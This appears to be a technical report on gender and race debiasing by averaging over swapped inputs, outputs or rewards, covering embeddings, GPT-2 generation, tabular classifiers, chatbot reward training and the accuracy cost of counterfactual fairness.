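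Language models can now resolve most uses of "they" that have a clear answer. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people and models to sort 174 examples from Reddit into plural uses, generic uses such as "any expert worth their salt", and uses for one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of the human annotators with a language background. But Kimi K3's hardest category was "they" for a specific person, the use that matters most here. Hartmann also left out completely ambiguous examples, and the sentence about Anna and Mark would be one without further context.

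The encoder may also handle the "they" version badly. When Lund and colleagues rewrote test sentences with singular "they", the scores of three grammar-correction systems fell by 6.2 to 9.5 points. Swapping male and female words changed the scores by less than one point. A typical mistake was changing "They are a linguist" to "They are linguists". *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) notes that language models can also replace "they" with "he" or "she".

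Newer pronouns such as "xe" would add more versions, and the number grows quickly when a text mentions several people. Zmigrod and colleagues made a copy for every combination of genders in a sentence. With three options per person, a reference letter that mentions four people would have $3^4 = 81$ versions. Changing only the applicant's pronouns would keep the number at three, if the program could identify which pronouns refer to the applicant.

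Nothing in the method makes the midpoint between "he" and "she" a neutral embedding that also suits non-binary people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vector for "nurse" has one coordinate for gender and one for plurality. It is (0.8, 0) with "she", (−0.4, 0) with "he" and (0.1, 0.9) with "they", where the 0.9 arises because "they" is usually plural in the training data. The midpoint of the "he" and "she" versions is (0.2, 0), which is close to the "they" version in gender but far from it in plurality.

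Averaging all three gives about (0.17, 0.3). Every nurse then has the same vector, but that vector slightly resembles one for a group. There appear to be no published tests of three-way averages, or of how close the male-female midpoint comes to the embedding of a real sentence about a non-binary person. The studies of biographies and recommendation letters recorded only two genders, so they don't show how much a text's content reveals about non-binary people.

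## Does averaging work for models that generate text?

Averaging works for text generators if the program also swaps the gendered words in the output. In a 2022 test on GPT-2, this made the model describe men and women in equivalent ways, but it slightly worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text, probably because of pronouns. More recent methods for chatbots average the rewards used in training instead. This requires no extra computation when the chatbot answers a question, but it reduces bias without guaranteeing equal treatment.

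### Swapping the output back

A text generator writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the program picks one.

A generator that used averaged embeddings would receive the same input for "My mother said that" and "My father said that", so it would have no basis for choosing between "she" and "he" as the next word. Averaging the two lists of output probabilities would cause the same problem.

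A generator therefore needs a different kind of fairness: if someone swaps the prompt, the output should swap too. Mathematicians call this equivariance, whereas an invariant output stays the same. Basu and colleagues achieve it with this formula:

$$M_G(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} g^{-1} M(gx)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $M(x)$ is the list of next-word probabilities, $G$ is the group of swaps, $|G|$ is their number, and $g^{-1}$ undoes the swap $g$. For gender, the group has only the swap $g$, which undoes itself, and the identity, so the formula becomes

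$$M_G(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[M(x) + g\,M(gx)\big].$$

Applied to a list of probabilities, $g$ exchanges the values for "mother" and "father" and leaves the value for "doctor" where it is.

The table shows this for a vocabulary of four words, with invented numbers.

| Next-word probabilities | mother | father | nurse | doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model after "She is a" | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
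| Original model after "He is a" | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| The "He is a" row, swapped back | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Averaged model after "She is a" | 0.35 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Averaged model after "He is a" | 0 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The averaged model gives "doctor" the same probability after "She is a" as after "He is a", and it gives "father" a probability of zero after "She is a". If the program averaged the first two rows without swapping back, that probability would be 0.15.

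To write a longer text, the program adds the chosen word to the prompt and its counterpart to the swapped prompt, then runs the model on both again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the equality carries over to whole texts:

$$P(gX_2 \mid gX_1) = P(X_2 \mid X_1)$$

where $X_1$ is the prompt and $X_2$ the continuation. If the prompt has no gendered words, then $gX_1 = X_1$, and the model must be as likely to write "he" as "she" after "The nurse said that". Unfortunately, the same applies to "The pregnant patient said that", because "pregnant" isn't on the list of gendered words.

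### Why this is the closest fair model

Of all the models that respect the swap, the averaged one stays closest to the original. Basu and colleagues look for the model $M_G$ that minimises

$$\sum_{g \in G} \big\|M(gx) - M_G(gx)\big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad M_G(gx) = g\,M_G(x).$$

As with embeddings, the solution is a mean. The only new step is to undo the swap inside each term, which reorders the probabilities without changing any distance. The averaging formula is the mean of the resulting lists of probabilities, and it satisfies the constraint.

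In the example, averaging moves each of the two lists by a squared distance of 0.105, for a total of 0.21. No other model that respects the swap could have a smaller total.

However, squared distance does not account for grammar. Moving some probability from "nurse" to "doctor" counts the same as moving it from "her" to "his", even if "his" makes the sentence wrong.

### The test on GPT-2

Basu and colleagues applied the formula to a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, without training it further.

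The model completed prompts such as "The woman was known for" and "The man worked as". Five prompts concerned respect and five concerned occupation. The researchers compared women with men, Black with White people, and gay with straight people. The model wrote 100 continuations of up to 15 tokens for each prompt, giving 500 texts per group for each type of prompt. A classifier labelled each text positive, negative, neutral or other, according to how respectfully it described the person. Its labels match human judgements about 80% of the time.

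The original GPT-2 treated the groups clearly differently. Averaging reduced the differences, as the formula guarantees. With the same random seed, the averaged model wrote identical texts about a gay man and a straight man, apart from the words "gay" and "straight".

The classifier nevertheless labelled three of five example pairs differently. For example, it called a text about a man "well-known for his love of playing the same-sex couple" neutral when the man was straight and negative when he was gay. The small differences that remained therefore came from the classifier, not the averaged model.

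Averaging with the gender list harmed the text, raising perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 23.85 to 24.82. Perplexity stayed at 23.85 with the race list, which contained only "Black" and "White".

Pronouns probably explain most of the rise. The swap requires one-to-one pairs, so Basu and colleagues left "his", "him" and "her" out of their word list. Their method treats every word outside the list as neutral, like "book", and averages its probability over both prompts. The averaged model is then as likely to write "his" after "The woman lost" as after "The man lost".

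Basu and colleagues call the increase in perplexity, about 4%, negligible. But perplexity is averaged over every word in the articles, and most words are not pronouns, so the damage to sentences about people could be much larger.

The swap also exchanges single entries in the model's vocabulary. It can't cover a name or word that the tokenizer splits into several tokens.

### The relaxed version

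Basu and colleagues also tested a relaxed version that pairs only "man" with "woman" and exempts "he", "she", "his", "her" and "him". An exempt word keeps the probability GPT-2 gives it after the original prompt. Perplexity was then 23.86, almost the same as the original model's.

However, the relaxed version guarantees equal probabilities only for the next word, not for whole texts, and only if that word is not exempt. If GPT-2 gives "he" a higher probability than "she" after "The doctor said that", the relaxed version does too. The program also doesn't swap pronouns in prompts, so its swapped copy of "The man said he was" is "The woman said he was".

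Taken literally, the rule can also produce probabilities that don't add up to one. If "doctor" were exempt in the table above, the total would be 0.75 after "She is a" and 1.25 after "He is a". Rescaling both totals to one would give "nurse" a probability of 0.40 for a woman and 0.24 for a man, even though "nurse" is not exempt.

### Equal but not better

In a follow-up paper, *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models*, Basu, Katdare and colleagues (2023) found that plain averaging often works badly without further training. They observed that when GPT-2 describes one group negatively, averaging spreads the negative descriptions to the other group. Both groups are then treated equally, but one is treated worse than before.

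The problem is clearer in a test where a small network learned to translate simple commands, such as "run twice" into "RUN RUN". Its training data contained "jump" only on its own, but the test included commands such as "jump twice". The researchers averaged the network's outputs over a swap of "jump" and "run". Accuracy rose from 0% to only 7.1% on the test and fell from 99.1% to 62.5% on the validation set. The network could handle "run twice" but not "jump twice", so the average mixed a good output with a bad one.

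Further training largely solves this. In the 2022 paper, the averaged network reached 97.9% on the same kind of test after 10,000 more training steps.

Basu and colleagues proposed a weighted average for cases without such training:

$$M_G^{\lambda}(x) = \frac{\sum_{g} \lambda(gx)\, g^{-1} M(gx)}{\sum_{g} \lambda(gx)}$$

A small neural network learns the positive weight $\lambda$ for each version of the input. The result remains consistent with the swap because each weight depends on the version itself, not on which version came first.

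The extreme case, called "equizero", gives all the weight to the version with the better score. It reached 75.2% on the command test without further training. With GPT-2, the program writes five tokens for each version of the prompt, scores both texts with the respect classifier and keeps the better one. It then adapts that text for the other group and repeats. The descriptions became more equal and more positive.

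This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the same classifier selected and scored the texts, and the earlier experiment had shown that it was biased. The most flattering text may also be false, which matters little for an imaginary man in a GPT-2 prompt but would matter in a reference letter.

### Averaging a classifier's predictions

Many automated decisions use a table of facts about a person instead of a text. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, apply averaging to classifiers that take a recorded attribute, such as sex, as one of their inputs. They run the classifier once with each value and average the two probabilities:

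$$\hat{f}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x,0) + f(x,1)\big]$$

Here $x$ contains all the other facts. The output is a single probability, so it has no gendered words to swap back. The program doesn't need the person's sex as an input, because it tries both values.

Arévalo and Oliva tested three kinds of classifier on three datasets. On the Adult dataset, the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. The gap in the table is the percentage-point difference between the shares of men and women for whom the classifier predicts a high income.

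| Classifier on Adult | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7 | 11.6 | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Random forest | 19.3 | 18.4 | 84.1% | 84.5% |
| XGBoost | 18.5 | 16.5 | 86.9% | 86.8% |

Accuracy hardly changed, but most of the gap remained. The pattern was similar for race in COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, where the gap for logistic regression fell from 23.6 to 16.3 points. On German Credit, where the comparison was by age, the gap fell from 10.7 to 5.1 points.

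The main weakness is that averaging leaves every correlated feature unchanged. In the Adult data, education, capital gains and marital status all correlate with sex. The size of the correction shows why this matters:

$$\big|f(x,a) - \hat{f}(x)\big| = \tfrac{1}{2}\big|f(x,a) - f(x,1-a)\big|$$

Averaging moves a prediction by half as much as changing only the recorded sex would. For the random forest, the effect of changing the recorded sex was apparently small, so most of the forest's information about sex probably came from other features. For the car insurer that sets prices by car colour, averaging over race would change nothing, because the insurer never uses race as an input.

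Arévalo and Oliva prove that averaging gives both groups equal average predictions if the other features are independent of the attribute. They acknowledge that none of their datasets meets this condition.

They also state an upper limit on the remaining difference in error rates between groups and propose it as a fairness certificate. The limit is half the average change in the prediction when someone flips the attribute, calculated separately for each true outcome. This limit doesn't hold in general. The car insurer's predictions don't change when someone flips race, so the limit would be zero, yet the insurer still overcharges one group.

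Other methods narrowed the gap more but lost more accuracy. With logistic regression on Adult, a method that changes decisions near the cutoff reduced the gap to 4.6 points, but accuracy fell to 78.4%.

### Averaging rewards during training

Demir and colleagues use averaging to train a chatbot. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that has learned from people's preferences how to score answers. In a common method called GRPO, the chatbot writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.

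The reward model can itself be biased. Demir and colleagues scored identical answers under a male and a female version of the prompt. The male version got the higher score in 73.8% of comparisons, by 0.24 points on average.

The reward model's preference for male prompts was 0.38 points for answers that the chatbot had written to male prompts and 0.09 for answers it had written to female prompts. A constant preference would do no harm, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. But this difference means that the reward model favours answers written for the gender in the prompt, which trains the chatbot to answer men and women differently.

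The first remedy, Reward Symmetrization, averages two scores for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$r^{\text{pair}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[r(x, y) + r(x', \tau(y))\big]$$

Here $x'$ is the swapped prompt, and $\tau(y)$ is the answer after a reversible word swap. This applies swap averaging to a reward instead of an embedding. An answer and its swapped copy always get the same averaged reward.

However, equal rewards don't force the chatbot to give equal answers. Averaging doesn't penalise a gap between an answer's scores under the two prompts, so an answer that scores 10 and 2, for an average of 6, beats one that scores 5 under both. The method also never compares the answers the chatbot writes for men with those it writes for women.

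In one example, the chatbot trained with Reward Symmetrization gave a man a neutral comparison of fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages, but told a woman that fixed rates were safer for women because they have lower average incomes and more career breaks. In other answers, it added paragraphs about gender that nobody had asked for. Demir and colleagues suspect that such paragraphs score well under both prompts.

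### Matching the rewards

The methods that Demir and colleagues prefer penalise the gap directly. The simpler one, Reward Expectation Matching, compares the average reward $\mu$ of the answers to one prompt with the average reward $\mu'$ of the answers to its swapped copy. It adds a penalty to the training:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2$$

Scores under different prompts have no common scale, because a reward model learns only which of two answers to the same prompt people prefer. Adding five points to every score under one prompt would not affect the reward model's training, but it would change $\mu - \mu'$. The penalty could then push the chatbot to correct a difference unrelated to its answers.

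The second method, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, solves this by comparing scores under the same prompt:

$$L^{\tau} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\Big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\Big)^2$$

Let $x$ be the woman's question about mortgages and $x'$ the man's, with answers $y$ and $y'$. The first term compares two average scores under the woman's prompt, one for the answers the chatbot wrote for her and one for its answers to the man, rewritten for a woman. The second term makes the same comparison under the man's prompt. If the reward model adds the same number of points to every answer under one prompt, those points cancel out.

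If the answers written for the woman score higher under her prompt than the rewritten ones, training takes some credit away from the best of her answers and gives extra credit to the man's answers that would have suited her well. Demir and colleagues set the weight of this correction at 0.1 because 0.2 lowered answer quality.

The method still matches only averages. Two sets of answers can have the same average score but differ in content, so a zero penalty doesn't prove equal treatment.

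### Results on quality and bias

Demir and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They first trained it on 10,000 prompts that did not refer to people, to limit its initial bias. They then trained it on prompt pairs about gender and race. The main results combine gender and race.

All the methods achieved similar rewards on new prompts that didn't mention people, so by this measure debiasing reduced quality little, if at all.

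Ordinary GRPO did worst on bias. It had the largest gap on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, and the lowest accuracy on questions that require equal treatment. Three language models also scored the chatbot's free-form answers on whether the advice, the assumed ability and the tone would stay the same for the other group, and whether the answer commented on gender or race unprompted. Ordinary GRPO scored lowest on all four criteria, and Transformed Reward Expectation Matching scored highest overall.

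For example, one pair of prompts was about the schooling of a typical male or female chef. After ordinary training, the chatbot wrote that women chefs excel in areas such as plant-based cuisine. The pair scored 61 out of 100 after ordinary training and 92 after training with the transformed method.

The judges' scores are noisy. Each judge saw one answer at a time, and agreement between judges, corrected for chance, was only fair (a weighted kappa of 0.26 on prompts where gender and race should not matter). Because there are many answers, the averages are more reliable than any single score.

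All of the methods slowed the growth of bias during training, but the chatbot still ended with more bias than it had at the start.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss the problem. Demir and colleagues tried a method that penalises differences in next-word probabilities between the two prompts. It did well on these tests, but in longer answers the chatbot still inserted phrases about gender or race.

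### Prompts where gender matters

Equal answers are wrong for some prompts, such as a request for notable female filmmakers. Demir and colleagues therefore had a language model sort 2,582 prompt pairs into three classes, using a policy written with experts. In 1,737 pairs the answers should match, in 379 they should differ, and in 466 either approach is acceptable.

In a separate experiment, they trained on a mixture of prompts. They applied Reward Symmetrization or the transformed method only to pairs of prompts whose answers should match, and used the ordinary reward for all other prompts.

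Ordinary training lowered the judges' scores on prompts where the answers should differ, while either remedy kept them near their starting level. But on multiple-choice questions that require different treatment, the transformed method was less accurate than both ordinary training and Reward Symmetrization. The DiscrimEval gap ended at the same level under all three methods. Selective training seems to preserve useful differences in free-form answers, but it may make a chatbot recognise differences too rarely elsewhere.

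### Two passes or one round of training

As with embeddings, the second pass roughly doubles the computation, but running the passes in parallel can reduce the delay. When Basu and colleagues averaged over four rotations of an image, training time for one image classifier rose only from 54 to 62 seconds, while memory use rose from 2.6 to 6.7 gigabytes. A busy chatbot service has little spare capacity, so it would probably need about twice as many chips.

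For a simple classifier, the cost hardly matters. Arévalo and Oliva measured one or two extra milliseconds per 100 predictions with logistic regression.

Training instead takes a fixed amount of compute. Each of Demir and colleagues' runs took about 30 hours on three GPUs, or 90 GPU-hours, and afterwards every answer needs only one pass. If a second pass took one GPU-second per answer, averaging the outputs would use those 90 GPU-hours after 324,000 answers. Training compares even better in practice, because developers usually train chatbots with rewards anyway, so the extra work is mainly scoring the swapped answers.

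A developer has to repeat the training for every new model, though, and must be able to change its weights. Averaging the outputs works on an already trained model, but it requires the full list of next-word probabilities at every step. A company whose chatbot service returns only text can't use either method.

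## Does the averaged embedding keep the meaning of the sentence?

Averaging probably keeps most of a sentence's meaning, but nobody seems to have measured how much. The averaged vector stays close to the original if the encoder gives the two versions similar vectors. However, it may be unlike any vector the encoder produces for real text, which could cause errors in programs that use it. Averaging also removes gender when it is needed to understand the sentence, such as when a pronoun shows which of two people won a prize.

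Uriot (2024) writes in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* that it is "unclear whether the resulting embedding would still make sense". The geometry of the average partly answers this question.

### How close the average is to the original

Many encoders scale every vector to length one. The usual measure of similarity between two such vectors is their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Let $a = f(x)$ and $b = f(s(x))$ be the vectors of a sentence and its swapped copy, let $m$ be their average, and let $c = a \cdot b$ be their cosine. The squared length of the average is

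$$\|m\|^2 = \Big\|\frac{a+b}{2}\Big\|^2 = \frac{1 + 2c + 1}{4} = \frac{1+c}{2}$$

so its length is $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$. To get its cosine with the original, divide the dot product $a \cdot m$, which is also $(1+c)/2$, by this length. The result is the same number again:

$$\cos(a, m) = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

By symmetry, the average has the same cosine with the swapped copy. If $c = 0.9$, the average's length and its cosine with each version are both 0.975, so it is 13 degrees from each. If $c = 0.5$, both numbers are 0.866 and the angle is 30 degrees.

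No one appears to have published values of $c$ for gender swaps. The closest measurements come from *What is in a name?* (2025), which compared versions of book summaries that differed only in people's names. Across twelve embedding models, the mean cosine between two versions ranged from 0.749 to 0.91. At those values, the average of the two embeddings would have a cosine of 0.935 to 0.977 with each. A gender swap could move the embedding more, because it also changes pronouns and titles, or less if the text contains few names.

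Whether 0.975 is close enough depends on the task. A search tool compares a query with thousands of documents, and the best match may score only 0.01 above the next. An experiment by Saillenfest shows how a vector can keep its general meaning but change its neighbours. After his method erased gender from GloVe vectors, the correlation between their similarities and human ratings of word pairs was 0.71, compared with 0.70 before, but each word kept only 19% of its nearest neighbours. His method transforms the vectors instead of averaging the embeddings of two texts, so the percentage may be quite different for swap averaging.

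Averaging can also distort a search ranking in a way that has nothing to do with meaning. For a query vector $q$ of length one, the cosine with the averaged document is

$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(q \cdot a + q \cdot b)}{\sqrt{(1+c)/2}}$$

Suppose both versions of a document score 0.60 against the query. If $c = 0.9$, the average scores 0.616, and if $c = 0.5$, it scores 0.693. A document without gendered words keeps its score of 0.60, so it ranks below the others although it matches the query equally well. A developer can avoid this by not rescaling the average to unit length and ranking by the dot product, which equals the mean of the two original scores.

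### Whether a program can read the midpoint

The average of two sentence embeddings may not match the embedding of any sentence, just as the midpoint between two points on a circle lies inside the circle rather than on it. Rescaling the average to length one restores its length, but its direction may still be one that no real sentence has.

This doesn't matter for a program that only takes a weighted sum of the coordinates. With weights $w$, its output for the average is

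$$w \cdot m = \tfrac{1}{2}(w \cdot a + w \cdot b)$$

which is always halfway between its outputs for the two versions. A neural network can behave differently. Suppose that one coordinate is 1 for "she" and −1 for "he", and that a network squares it to check whether a pronoun refers to one particular person. The result is 1 for both pronouns but 0 for their midpoint, so the network no longer recognises the pronoun. The average could have a cosine of 0.975 with both originals and still fail in this way, because the cosine treats all directions alike and the network does not.

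Several experiments have put midpoints into language models and let the later layers process them. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) replaced a word in a prompt with a mixture of the input vectors for "apples" and "bananas". The models treated every mixture as a fruit. When asked whether it was red, their answers changed smoothly from yes to no as the share of "bananas" increased. But when asked for its most common colour, several models answered "green" for mixtures near the middle, although they answered "red" for apples and "yellow" for bananas. These models still processed the midpoint as something meaningful, but gave it a property that neither word suggested. The answer isn't absurd, since some apples and all unripe bananas are green.

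Other midpoints are harder to interpret. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Moving a model's internal vector in a straight line from one answer to another made the probability jump between days that are not next to each other. Near the midpoint, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single valid answer.

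Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, also moved in small steps from one prompt's internal vector to another's and measured how much the model's output changed. They did this after the first layer, with prompts that differed only in the last word. The output of a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, changed at a steady rate when the two prompts had similar meanings. When the meanings differed, it hardly changed at first, then changed sharply, then hardly changed again.

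One of the pairs with the jump was "And then she picked up the phone to call her" and the same sentence ending in "him". These sentences differ in grammar as well as gender, so the jump may not be due to gender alone. The model treated "her" as a possessive and predicted "mom" next, whereas after "him" it predicted a full stop.

If the output jumps between a sentence and its swapped copy, the midpoint may be close to the jump. A slight change in the vector then determines whether the network processes it as the original sentence or the swapped one. Two sentences that differ only in gender may behave more like Janiak and colleagues' similar pairs, for which the midpoint doesn't cause this problem. But the jumps were sharper in larger models, and in the larger Qwen2 models the similar pairs behaved more like the dissimilar ones.

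According to *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), points between the vectors of weekdays may represent intermediate values, or they may only connect separate states and have no meaning of their own. For gender, the hope is that the midpoint represents a person of unspecified gender. Uriot gives a reason to doubt this. In tests of 19 embedding models, adding "This person is a woman" to a text about someone's profession had the expected effect on the vector, but the models generally failed to represent the statement that the person's gender was unknown. If encoders handle an explicit statement of neutrality badly, the midpoint may not have a neutral meaning either.

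A misread midpoint would not make the method unfair, because the program would make the same mistake about men and women.

### Search and similarity tests

Researchers usually test whether embeddings preserve meaning by comparing the cosine similarities of sentence pairs with human ratings, or by checking whether a query retrieves the right documents. There appear to be no published results from either test for swap-averaged embeddings. The closest evidence is from the 2019 experiment, where averaging lowered the coreference system's score on OntoNotes by less than two points, but that system also used unaveraged inputs.

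A standard test might also overstate how well averaging preserves meaning, because many of its texts would contain no gendered words and their averages would be identical to their ordinary embeddings. Reporting results separately for texts with gendered words would avoid this problem.

Some of those results are predictable. "A man is playing the guitar" and "A woman is playing the guitar" have the same averaged embedding, so their cosine similarity is 1, but people would probably rate the sentences as very similar rather than identical. A search tool that averaged its queries would return the same documents for "first woman to win a Nobel Prize" as for "first man to win a Nobel Prize".

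Averaging only the documents would do less damage. If someone searches for "my husband snores", a page about husbands matches the query better than its gender-swapped copy. The query's dot product with the average is the mean of the two scores, so the page keeps half of that advantage. But an otherwise identical page about wives gets the same score, because both pages have the same average.

Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, found that gender and relevance are also mixed inside search models. They used 118 queries for which gender should not matter, and documents in male, female and neutral versions. In five small models, they copied internal values from one version to another to see which values changed the score. The differences began in the vectors of the gendered words and, in most of the models, passed through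 a few attention heads (components that move information between words) in the last layers.

The same heads also responded to words shared by the query and the document. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", switching off these heads did not close the gap between the neutral and gendered documents. The neutral document had a legitimate reason to match the query because it contained "partner".

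Swap averaging doesn't change the attention heads, but it can't separate gender bias from relevant gender information either. If the query contains a gendered word, swapping the gendered words in the document also changes how well the document matches that word. Chen and colleagues note that gender should sometimes affect the ranking, as in searches about pregnancy or ovarian cancer, where documents about women should come first.

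### Sentences about two people

In "Anna told Mark that she had won", only the pronoun's gender shows who won. If the program swaps the names as well as the pronoun, the copy is "Mark told Anna that he had won", and the winner is still the speaker.

Even then, the averaged embedding keeps this fact only if the encoder stores it in a form that doesn't depend on gender. The table shows why, using three invented coordinates. The first is 1 if the speaker won and −1 if the listener won. The second is the winner's gender and the third is the speaker's, with 1 for female and −1 for male.

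| Sentence | Who won | Winner's gender | Speaker's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna told Mark that she had won" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Mark told Anna that he had won" | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average of these two | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Anna told Mark that he had won" | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| "Mark told Anna that she had won" | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average of these two | −1 | 0 | 0 |

After averaging, an encoder with all three coordinates still distinguishes the two situations, but one with only the two gender coordinates does not, because both averages are (0, 0).

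Before averaging, a program could identify the winner from the gender coordinates alone, because their product is 1 if the speaker won and −1 if the listener won. The product of their averages is 0 in both cases. To preserve this information, the encoder must multiply the coordinates before averaging, so it must already have resolved whom the pronoun refers to.

In the averaged version of the first sentence, the word vectors in Anna's and Mark's places are both the mean of "Anna" and "Mark". They differ only because of their position and context. The pronoun's vector is the mean of "she" and "he", so a coreference system can no longer use gender to match the pronoun with a name.

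Later layers are more likely than the input layer to have resolved the pronoun, which is a reason to average those instead. Xie and colleagues' results with gender-swapped fiction passages are mildly encouraging, because their coreference system usually did equally well on both versions. But the system processed each version separately and could use gender both times, so the average of its internal vectors might not show who the pronoun refers to.

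The loss affects only some texts. In "Anna told Mary that she had won", the pronoun doesn't show who won even before averaging. A reference letter about one applicant also loses little, unless it mentions a supervisor of the other gender and readers need "he" and "she" to tell the two apart.

### Gender that belongs to the meaning

Averaging does not distinguish between gender that the sentence states and gender that the model assumes. In "My mother is a nurse", the program replaces "mother" with "father", so the averaged vector lies midway between the vectors for the two words. Averaging also removes the gender that "nurse" picked up from "mother", even though this nurse is a woman, but it keeps any stereotype about nurses that both versions share.

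Swapping can also turn a true statement into a false one. "Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize" becomes a claim about the first man to win one, and the average gives both claims equal weight.

Removing only the stereotype from inside the model would be better, but models seem to use many of the same components for factual and stereotyped gender. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B with almost 7,000 prompts. Some had a factual answer, such as "The woman is nice, isn't", which should continue with "she". Others invited a stereotype, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't". Further prompts had the models name a person's gender directly.

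For each type of prompt, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections within the model that could reproduce at least 80% of its behaviour. Then they tried each circuit on the other types of prompt. In Llama, the circuit for naming the gender of a stereotyped person, such as a nurse, fully reproduced the model's performance at naming the gender of someone described with a pronoun. Circuits for factual prompts also worked well on stereotypical ones. Part of this overlap may come from steps that all the prompts require, such as finding the subject of the sentence.

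Veloso and Schütze also switched off the individual neurons that contributed most to stereotypical answers. The table gives the average probability of the expected answer in Llama, as a share of the combined probability of the expected answer, the opposite-gender answer and a third option, usually a neutral word.

| Prompts | All neurons on | 10 switched off | 50 switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 67.7% | 63.6% | 47.0% |
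| Factual | 91.5% | 90.1% | 79.9% |

With 50 neurons off, the model favored the wrong gender on 5.5% of the factual prompts, compared with none before. Switching off random neurons had no significant effect, so the damage was specific to these neurons. The researchers also tried switching off only the neurons that mattered for stereotypes but not for the factual prompts, but the effect was too weak to change the model's answers.

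Veloso and Schütze conclude that factual gender and gender bias are "severely entangled". Their results support a slightly milder conclusion, that the two overlap a great deal but are distinct, since the stereotypical answers lost 20.6 points and the factual ones lost 11.6. A test that measured only stereotypes would have recorded the whole change as an improvement.

Swap averaging works on the text, so a developer can at least choose which words to swap. Leaving "mother" unchanged would keep the information that the person is a woman, but a program could then treat her worse because of it. No method can avoid this conflict, because a vector can't both reveal a person's gender and hide it.

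Zuo and colleagues describe a compromise for data with a known causal model, which ordinary text lacks. The developer decides which routes from gender to the outcome are unfair. The method keeps features outside those routes at their real values. For the other features, it calculates what the values would have been for the other gender and averages them with the real ones. For example, a hospital might keep a patient's ovarian cyst in the record but average the features that reflect how a doctor described her pain.

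It's simpler to store both vectors and choose between them by task. A developer could use the ordinary one for search and the averaged one for ranking job applicants. Demir and colleagues made a similar choice when they exempted from their chatbot training prompts whose answers should depend on gender.

### The smallest possible loss of accuracy

Even a perfect method has to give up some accuracy if the outcome really depends on gender. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, worked out the minimum. They make two main assumptions:

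- The hidden factors $U$ are independent of the protected attribute $A$.
- Once $A$ is known, the features $X$ determine $U$ exactly, and the reverse.

Under the second assumption, every person has exactly one counterfactual version. Let $\phi^*(x,a)$ be the most accurate prediction possible without any fairness requirement, and let $x'$ be the features that the person would have had in the other group $a'$. For squared error and for cross-entropy, a standard loss for classifiers, the most accurate predictor that is also counterfactually fair is

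$$\phi_{\text{fair}}(x,a) = P(A=a)\,\phi^*(x,a) + P(A=a')\,\phi^*(x',a')$$

This is a weighted average of the best predictions for the two versions, with each version weighted by how common its group is. The proof resembles the earlier one for the midpoint of two embeddings. A person and their counterfactual must receive the same prediction, and the weighted average is the single number with the smallest expected error over both.

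For squared error, the fair predictor's extra error compared with $\phi^*$ is

$$P(A=0)\,P(A=1)\;\mathbb{E}_U\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid U, A=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid U, A=0]\big)^2\Big]$$

The expression inside the square is the gap in the average outcome $Y$ between men and women with the same hidden factors. Suppose a disease affects 30% of such men and 10% of such women, and the two groups are equally large. The best predictions are 0.3 and 0.1, and the fair prediction is 0.2 for everyone. Each prediction moves by 0.1, so the extra squared error is $0.25 \times 0.2^2 = 0.01$.

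If 90% of the patients are men, the fair prediction is 0.28. The extra error falls to 0.0036, but men's predictions change by only 0.02 while women's change by 0.18. The most accurate fair predictor therefore changes the smaller group's predictions more. An equally weighted average would again predict 0.2 for everyone, with an extra error of 0.01.

The same formula applies if a company has hired 30% of male applicants and 10% of equally qualified female applicants. The extra error is again 0.01 if the groups are the same size, but the predictor loses only its ability to reproduce the company's discrimination. The formula measures accuracy against the recorded outcomes, whether or not they were fair.

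For cross-entropy, the extra error is $I(A; Y \mid U)$, the information that gender provides about the outcome once the hidden factors are known. In both cases, the extra error is zero if gender makes no difference to the outcome for people with the same hidden factors.

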